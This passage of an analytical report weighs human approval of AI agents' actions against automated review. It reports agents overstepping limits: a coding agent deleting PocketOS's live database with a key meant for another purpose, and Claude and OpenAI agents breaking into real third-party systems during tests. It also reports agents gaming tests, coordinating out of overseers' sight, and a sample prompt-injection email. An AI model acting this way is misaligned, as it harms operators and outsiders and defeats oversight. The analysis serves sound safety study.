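Whether finding six extra commands in 1,053 is worthwhile depends on how much harm each would have done and how long people spent finding them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer accounts, quotes an engineer who still approves every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. The engineer weighs the time saved against what the agent might get wrong and "how catastrophic that would be".

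That judgement can be put into a formula. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *d* the detection rate, and *c* the cost of reviewing one action. Without review, the expected loss per action is *p* × *L*. With review, a share *d* of the harmful actions never happens, so the expected loss falls to (1 − *d*) × *p* × *L*, but the operator pays *c* every time. Review is worth having if the saving exceeds the cost:

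*c* < *d* × *p* × *L*

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a reviewer who earns $60 an hour spends five seconds checking each action. Each check then costs 8.3 cents. At the 13.6% detection rate from Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer would catch one harmful action in about 73,500 checks, which would cost about $6,100. If a harmful action typically costs less than that, review costs more than it saves.

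| Who checks | Detection rate | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| A tester early in a session | 17% | $4,900 |
| A tester, average | 13.6% | $6,100 |
| A tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $16,700 |
| A person as good as the automated reviewer | 89% | $940 |
| A tester checking whatever the automated reviewer allows | 0.6% | $146,000 |

The last row uses the six commands (0.6% of the total) that only the testers stopped. If an operator already has a good automated reviewer, the losses at stake would have to be very large to justify having a person click through every command as well.

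Catching 89% of harmful actions takes longer than five seconds, however. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Suppose that two minutes of careful reading would be enough to catch 89%. At $60 an hour, that costs $2 per action, and the break-even loss rises to about $22,500. Careful reading catches six or seven times as many harmful actions as a glance but costs 24 times as much. With harm this rare, it becomes the better choice only when a single harmful action would cost more than about $25,000.

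The formula leaves out the cost of refusing harmless actions. If the 3% of prompts that Claude Code's users reject are mostly for harmless actions, and each rejection wastes a minute, the average check costs 3 cents more and the break-even loss rises from $6,100 to about $8,300. In the formula, *L* is also only the loss that a refusal prevents, which is small if somebody would soon notice the action and undo it.

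The break-even losses depend most on the assumed rate of one harmful action in 10,000. If the true rate is one in 1,000, they all fall by a factor of ten. Most operators don't know their own rate, and few keep the records needed to work it out. Wu and colleagues found that only 20% of the developers they surveyed logged or audited what their agents did.

### Removing review or redesigning it

Some people conclude from results like these that operators should drop human approval because it takes time, catches little and gives false comfort. Others conclude that approval fails because of how it works now, and that operators should change what they ask people to look at.

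Many users have already stopped reviewing their agents' actions, and some have regretted it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Human review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent's actions were approved automatically. The reports don't show how often automatic approval causes harm, since people rarely report sessions that went well, but they do show what can happen when an operator removes human approval and puts nothing in its place. Anthropic's engineers describe the automated reviewer as a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step backward for anyone who actually examines every action.

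The argument that human review gives false comfort is older than AI agents. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies on how officials should oversee algorithms used in courts, policing and welfare. It found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because promising a human check makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors onto junior staff.

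Green would have governments justify their use of algorithms rather than let the algorithms decide alone. Before using one, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. This process would be far too elaborate for a small business with an agent, but its operator still has no good reason to rely on human review without evidence of what the reviewer catches.

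Proposals to redesign approval often start by asking people to approve fewer actions. OpenAI says that with its automated reviewer, Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode. A good filter raises *p* in the formula for the actions that people still see. Suppose it sends one action in 100 to a person, including 90% of the harmful ones. The chance that a reviewed action is harmful rises from 0.01% to 0.9%. The break-even loss for two minutes of careful reading then falls from $22,500 to about $250, which makes thorough review worthwhile for quite ordinary work.

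Showing people fewer prompts doesn't guarantee that they review each one more carefully. In Yan's study, a second group saw only 10 prompts instead of 18, because a model had already allowed eight harmless actions. They blocked 53.9% of the actions that went beyond the task, slightly fewer than the group that saw all 18. A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an action outside the task, they approved it two times in three. Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes, so fewer prompts may still help in long sessions, where fatigue has time to build up.

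Reviewing plans is a better use of people's attention, given how many plans Claude Code's users reject. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes designs in which people make one decision on a whole plan instead of answering a prompt at each step. But an agent may depart from the plan when something goes wrong. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automated reviewer blocked it. No one reading the plan could have objected to that step, because no sensible plan would have listed it.

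The two checks therefore suit different jobs. A person can state the work's purpose and limits, and a machine can check every step against them without getting tired. Yang and colleagues' results support this division. When they reran 128 tasks with each of the three agents and stated the limits in the request, no agent proposed an action outside those limits.

When a person has to approve an individual action, the prompt could be more helpful. In 31 of the file-damage reports, users had approved a prompt that showed a command without showing what it would do to their files. A prompt that reads "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that script. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

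Flagging doubtful cases also seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed cases with ChatGPT's advice, half of it containing planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's typical accuracy and a traffic light showing how reliable each recommendation was, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

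Reviewers might also improve if they found out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only 10 had included conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case. Those conditions tended to show better results from combining people and AI, though the evidence is tentative and no study had tested feedback directly. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught 28% of hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out, though practice could explain some of the improvement. Users normally learn nothing from permission prompts, because they may never connect a bad command they approved with the damage it caused.

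An operator can create that feedback, and measure *d* at the same time, by planting bad requests among the real ones. The kitchenware shop's owner could ask a friend to add twenty bad refund requests over a month, with the payment system set to ignore them, and count the refusals. If the owner refuses three, the estimate of *d* is 15%. At that rate, if one real refund in a hundred is a £40 mistake, glancing at each request saves about 6p on average. A five-second glance costs about 2p at £15 an hour.

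## Errors that build up, spread or cannot be undone

A £40 refund to the wrong customer costs the kitchenware shop £40, and its owner can weigh that loss against the five seconds it takes to check. The harm from other mistakes is harder to estimate one at a time. An early mistake in a long job may spoil everything that follows, a single command can wipe out a company's records, and if a hundred shops use the same agent, they may all go wrong on the same morning.

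### Long chains of small steps

Suppose each step of a job succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the whole job. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *q*ⁿ. The shop's agent makes five calls per refund, so if each call succeeds 99% of the time, about one refund in twenty goes wrong, or two in a week with 42 refunds. At the same success rate per step, a 100-step job succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it succeeds 90% of the time, and to reach 99% the agent must fail on no more than about one step in 10,000.

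If a reviewer checks every step and catches a share *d* of the errors in time to fix them, the failure rate per step falls from 1 − *q* to (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*). At the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers, the success rate of the 100-step job would rise from 37% to 42%. At the automated reviewer's 89%, it would rise to 90%. Those detection rates come from dangerous commands and might be quite different for ordinary mistakes, but a weak check clearly does little for a long job, even when applied at every step.

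Counting steps is awkward because a refund could be one step or five. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord instead measured jobs by how long a person would need to do them. He reanalysed results from METR, a nonprofit that runs agents on software tasks and records how long skilled people take over the same tasks. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it expects an agent to succeed half the time. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run alone, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people.

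Ord found that a model with a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a human fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, each agent has a half-life *T*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon). Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2 to the power −*t*/*T*. Doubling the length therefore squares the chance, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The horizon also shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises, to about a third of *T* for 80% success, a seventieth for 99% and a seven-hundredth for 99.9%.

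Hardly anyone would drop human review from an agent that fails half the time, so the horizons at higher reliability matter more here. METR publishes one at 80%. The table below gives the values that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists from METR's data file as of October 2026, with a last column added for the values a constant failure rate would predict.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, METR's estimate | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant |
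|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 hours |

All six models fall short of the prediction, some by a lot, but the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks.

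Newer models can finish longer tasks than the table shows. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate for tasks of that length, and most of the human times for METR's new tasks are estimates. The models did worse where success was a matter of judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

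Agents also seem to manage much shorter tasks in everyday work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. The extrapolated 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at roughly 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Some of the gap may not reflect the agents' abilities, because staff sometimes assign impossible tasks, and a few of those are enough to lower an 80% horizon.

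### Agents that repair their own errors

The *q*ⁿ formula doesn't account for errors that are later corrected. A coding agent that makes an error may still finish the job if it runs a test, sees it fail and rewrites the code. If it repairs nine errors in ten, a 1% error rate per step is effectively 0.1%, and the chance of completing the 100-step job returns to about 90%.

The assumption that steps are independent also fails when an agent can repair its mistakes. Whether a mistake at step 12 ruins the job depends on whether a later step exposes it and what the agent does then. Dependence can also spread a mistake. If the shop's agent copies down the wrong order number at its second call, the refund and the email will both go to the wrong person.

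An agent that recovers well from errors should fail less per hour as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) tested for this by fitting a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts whose failure rate changes with age, to METR's data. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ), where λ sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, it falls over time. κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. Hamilton takes the lower value for people as a sign that they are better at correcting errors.

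The result persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant failure rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord explains that, for a given 50% horizon, an agent with a falling failure rate is more reliable on very long tasks and less reliable on short ones than an agent with a constant rate. With a constant rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would reach 99% reliability on tasks of about ten minutes. With a falling rate (κ = 0.6), it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 40 seconds.

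Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Hamilton's Weibull curve fits the data no better than METR's own curve. The two nearly coincide in the middle but diverge at the extremes, where Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of METR's. An operator deciding whether to stop reviewing would probably want the 99% figure most, but METR (2026) says that horizons at 99% or above can't be fitted without much larger and better benchmarks.

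The failure rate may only appear to fall during a task because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half ten hours, and the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. It would complete 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks, with nearly all the ten-hour successes coming from the easier half. If every task had the same failure rate, an agent that completed 72% of one-hour tasks would complete only 4% of ten-hour tasks. The totals alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the agent becomes more reliable as it works. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length is compatible with a failure rate that rises within each task, even when a Weibull fit gives a κ below 1.

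Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short job and a long one. In all four experiments, which used two openly available models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the same first steps. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real work. But an operator who measures an agent's success rate per step on short jobs and raises it to the power *n* could overestimate the agent's chance of completing a long job of *n* steps.

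Agents can repair only the errors they notice. A failed test is hard to miss, but a payment company sends the same confirmation whether a refund goes to the right customer or the wrong one. An agent can also pass a test illegitimately, and without review that run would be accepted as finished work. When METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert. METR (2026) also found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a measure of how long a task the model can complete, depended heavily on how cheating was treated. The cheating included extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. According to Metavert, the horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

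### The deletion at PocketOS

An agent can also cause harm by trying to fix a problem, as happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted the company's live database. The company was using Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he wrote a little over 30 hours later.

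The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found that two credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. To do that it needed a token, a digital key, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web addresses, but it also worked for everything else at Railway. The volume held the live data, and Railway kept the volume's backups inside it, so the agent deleted both with a single command in nine seconds.

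The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* both describe a 30-hour outage. In Crane's account, the 30 hours were the time Railway had gone without saying whether it could recover the data. By then the rental firms were working again, with three months of records missing.

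PocketOS eventually got its data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says Railway's chief executive helped restore the data within an hour of joining the public discussion. The deletion still wasn't reversible in any useful sense, because undoing it took the provider's help and the rental firms had already lost a Saturday.

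#### Who was at fault

Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion, and it replied with a list of the rules it had broken. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge advises some caution because part of the story comes from the agent itself. A model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation from the record available to it, and that explanation may not match the actual cause.

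The agent is partly to blame whether or not that explanation is right. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it used a key meant for another purpose to delete the volume, without checking what the volume held. The project's rules prohibited destructive actions, and the agent was running on what Crane calls the best model the industry sold.

Railway's design made a bad command disastrous. If the token had worked only for web addresses, the agent would have got an error message. If the backups had been stored elsewhere, PocketOS could have restored recent data. Railway also didn't ask for confirmation before deleting a live volume.

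Crane says less about PocketOS's part. The company had left a powerful key where the agent could read it, though Crane says nobody there knew how powerful it was. It also had no recent backup outside Railway, whose documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that the company was using the agent on live infrastructure, not just in a test environment. Crane was angry with both suppliers and had already contacted lawyers when writing the account, which probably affected its emphasis.

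#### Where a person could have stepped in

A person approving every command would have seen the deletion before it ran. The command included the word "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID, but did not show that the volume held live data. A developer who knew the agent was working in staging could easily have made the same assumption as the agent. A more alert developer might have asked why mismatched credentials called for deleting anything, but given how Anthropic's testers did, reviewers can't be relied on to be that alert.

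An earlier chance to intervene came when the agent went looking for a key. But harnesses often let agents read files without asking for approval, so a developer might never have seen a prompt about it.

Monitoring could not have helped once the agent had sent the command. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but by then only Railway could do anything.

The best place for a human check was at Railway. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. If the message named the live database, it would also give the reader the fact that the command left out. A delay might work even better. If Railway had kept deleted volumes for two days before erasing them, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion that afternoon, even if nobody had been watching when it happened.

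### Losses that outrun the people watching

PocketOS lost its data to a single command. When software instead repeats a small action, the loss depends on how fast it acts and how long people take to notice and stop it. The classic example is Knight Capital, an American stock trading firm whose software did not use modern AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described what happened in a 2013 order against the firm.

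The trading firm Knight Capital was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician copied the code to seven of them and missed the eighth, and no second technician checked. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003, but it was still on the eighth server. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the switch turned the old function on, and the server sent orders again and again because the function no longer tracked which ones had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some four million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

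Knight had people at work the whole time. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. The tool that tracked the firm's positions had no automatic alarms and relied on a person watching it. When engineers stepped in, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused the same error on those servers as on the eighth.

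A second technician could have prevented all of this by spending a few minutes comparing the eight servers before the launch. Once trading had begun, a hard limit would have helped more than an attentive employee. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automated control enforced it.

The kitchenware shop has a small version of the same gap. The payment company caps each refund at £50 but doesn't limit the number of refunds. If something caused the agent to refund every message in the inbox, at half a minute each, it could pay out £6,000 an hour. An owner who went to bed at eleven might find £48,000 gone by seven. A daily limit of £200, set at the payment company, would limit the loss to £200 even if nobody was awake to stop the agent.

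### The same mistake in every copy

At Knight, the problem came from one server that differed from the rest. Businesses that use AI agents are more likely to have problems because their systems are too similar, since thousands of these businesses may be running copies of the same model.

Suppose a hundred shops use the same agent, and each copy has a 1% chance of misreading some unusual kind of request. If the copies err independently, one shop gets it wrong on average, and there is almost no chance that ten do. If all the copies read the request the same way, the average is still one shop, but 99 times out of 100 no shop has a problem, and the other time they all do. If *p* is the chance that one copy fails and ρ is the correlation between any two, the variance of the number of failures among *n* copies is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. For the hundred shops, that means a standard deviation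 of about one shop when ρ is 0 and about ten when ρ is 1. A payment company or an insurer that dealt with all hundred shops would notice the difference, although an individual owner wouldn't, because each shop's own risk is 1% either way.

METR's repeated runs give some idea of how alike copies of an agent are. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a second copy will fail 83% of the time on a task where the first has failed, compared with 50% if the two were independent. Retrying therefore helps less than it would with independent attempts. Three attempts by this agent would produce at least one success five times in eight, compared with seven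 times in eight if they were independent. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs across METR's data, when independence would predict about 60%.

Agreement of this kind doesn't prove that the copies made the same mistake, because two runs can fail for different reasons when a task is too hard for the model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence by comparing the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. So a shop owner who has one company's model check another's work gets a less independent opinion than it appears, and a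 second copy of the same model is likely to be even less independent.

Copies can also fail together because they share something besides the model. Railway's all-purpose tokens endangered every customer whose agent could find one. Crane also mentions a bug in Cursor's planning mode, which is meant to stop agents from acting until the user approves a plan. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged the bug in December 2025, after an agent deleted a user's files.

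When agents work together, one agent can act on another's mistake. If the shop's agent loses its record of an earlier order and buys sixty teapots twice, a supplier's agent might mistake this for rising demand and raise its price, and agents at other shops might then buy early to avoid paying more. Each would be responding sensibly to what it could see. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied records of agents working in teams and sorted their failures into 14 types. In some, an agent ignored what another had told it or withheld information the others needed. In others, the agents checked the work badly, so adding an agent to check the work does not guarantee that the team will stop an error.

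Shared mistakes do have one advantage, because more people have a chance to spot them. Suppose all hundred agents wrongly refuse one refund each in the same week. Each owner reads one decision in ten and recognises a bad one only 15% of the time. An individual owner has a 1.5% chance of catching the mistake, but there is a 78% chance that at least one of the hundred will. That owner can then tell the company that makes the agent, which can correct every copy at once. The company could also give each new version to five shops for a week before sending it to the other ninety-five, so that people have a chance to find a shared mistake while it affects only five shops.

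## Manipulated agents and agents that overstep

The agent at PocketOS was wrong about what it was deleting. An agent can also harm its operator without such a mistake, by competently doing something the operator did not want. Sometimes an outsider has misdirected it, usually through prompt injection, which hides instructions in what the agent reads. In other cases nobody interferes, but the agent oversteps by pursuing its task in ways its operator did not authorise and would have refused. The PocketOS agent also overstepped when it used a key meant for another purpose.

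### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A language model receives the kitchenware shop's returns policy, the owner's instructions and a customer's email all as text, with marks showing where each part came from. Companies train their models to give the operator's words priority, but a cleverly written email can sometimes override this learned tendency. For example, a customer complaining about a teapot might add a paragraph addressed to the shop's assistant, claiming that the owner wants the customer list sent to an outside accountant. If the agent complies, it will carry out this false instruction as competently as a real one.

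An owner who approves outgoing emails has a chance to stop this, because they know the shop has no such accountant. Without review, the attacker only has to fool the model, and can keep trying. An attack that works one time in a hundred has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred emails. The attacker can also write to every shop that uses the same agent. If the agent records the false accountant in its notes, it may send the list again next month.

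### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule for limiting what a successful attack can achieve. It treats prompt injection as an unsolved weakness of all language models. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse such attacks, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes input from sources that the operator can't trust.
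- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the agent has to read the attacker's instruction, reach the data and send it out, so removing any one prevents the theft. In Meta's examples, a research assistant may browse any website, but its browser holds none of the user's logins. A coding agent may change a company's internal systems, but it reads only material that has been filtered by author. A travel assistant reads the web and holds the user's private details, so a person confirms every booking and payment. An agent can also have different capabilities at different stages of a task. For instance, it can browse first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

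The shop's agent has all three properties. It reads strangers' emails, looks up customers' orders, and sends money and messages. Meta would not let such an agent run autonomously and requires at least human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The owner could change the agent instead. A returns form with an order number and a list of reasons to tick would leave little room for hidden instructions. Or the payment company could allow refunds only to the card that paid, and the harness could limit emails to a few fixed templates. A manipulated agent might then refund a teapot that wasn't broken, but it couldn't send anyone the customer list.

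The rule therefore allows full autonomy for agents with restricted powers. Its fallback for other agents, human approval, is less convincing. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Meta also expects asking a person to be "disruptive or ineffective" for agents that run in the background, and is studying whether a second agent could give the approval instead. The safety of an unattended agent with all three properties then depends on how well a machine can resist or catch an attack.

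### Seventy-two attacks on coding agents

The most favourable evidence comes from a July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, a testing company. The company wrote 72 scenarios with hidden instructions, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times against coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data.

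| Model | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Automated reviewer (auto mode) | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Automated reviewer | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

Most of the Claude models' resistance seems to come from the models themselves. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, which left the reviewer almost nothing to stop. OpenAI's reviewer had more to stop, and cut successes against GPT-5.6 Sol by about two thirds.

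Even with zero successes in 720 attempts on a model, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4% if every attempt were independent. But the attempts include ten runs of each attack, and counting each scenario once raises that limit to about 4%.

It is also unclear how far the result applies elsewhere. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 but reported results only for other models, so none of the attacks had been developed against the models they were tested on. A real attacker could develop attacks against the same model the victim uses. OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks, but Trajectory Labs had supplied the browser connection, and the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

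Anthropic's reviewer appears less effective when it has to catch harmful actions without the model's help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

Willison, the software developer who wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, describes an attack that he doubts any version of the reviewer could stop. A software package comes with ordinary-looking setup instructions that lead the agent to install a second package, which steals data. The installation looks like part of the job, so a reviewer checking whether it matches the user's request could easily approve it. Operators have good reason to use these reviewers, but the results aren't strong enough to justify abandoning Meta's limits on what an agent can reach.

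### The break-in at Hugging Face

Those limits are meant to guard against attacks by outsiders, and Meta warns that they don't protect against everything an agent may do by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, without any outsider misdirecting them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the records of about 1,300 agents. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

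OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared system for downloading software, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

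Around 95% of the agents involved ran a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off for the test.

The agents apparently wanted to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked, and hoped to find out at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned the scorer, 89 hoped to find solutions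 or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. No agent alerted a person, and at most six considered it.

OpenAI had already had a warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from its agents brought down the shared download system. A security investigation followed, and the company paused some of its tests, closed the weakness that had given agents administrator access, wiped the system and approved a restart on 7 July. The new message board was running the next day. The outage had alerted people to the agents' earlier activity, but fixing its immediate cause left the agents with the same impossible tasks and another way to communicate.

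### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

At the end of July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and published a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four incidents took place in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

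Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but fifteen systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies examining new packages. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

In the other three incidents, the model had got stuck. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag at the fictional company it was supposed to attack, so it moved on to a real company with almost the same name, downloaded user records and deleted an account. An internal research model lost its target when a timer shut the machine down. It searched for the target, broke into someone else's system, and stopped after recognising a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable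 and tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the session, but it also broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information.

The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August, after its first search had missed it. With an audit that late, Anthropic could do little for the affected party beyond notifying it.

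Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but models can also overstep while using access they are meant to have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions online.

### Recklessness, mistaken belief or hidden aims

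Anthropic first attributed the break-ins mainly to the models' mistaken belief that their targets were part of a simulation. It based this explanation on what the models had written, and in September it said that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

Anthropic's researchers later took the evidence Mythos 5 had encountered and showed it, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model that hadn't seen the rest of the session. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output had clearly identified the system as real at only about 1% of its steps. The model could evidently recognise a real system, but during the task it kept producing reasons to call the system fake, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

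The researchers also replayed the session with altered evidence. When they added stronger signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the planned upload, and in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

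Opus 4.7 wrote that the company was real, so a belief in a simulation can't explain what it did. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site and the name matched. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but it conceded every time it was asked who had given the authorisation that nobody had. By contrast, Wijk and colleagues found none among the OpenAI agents that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task.

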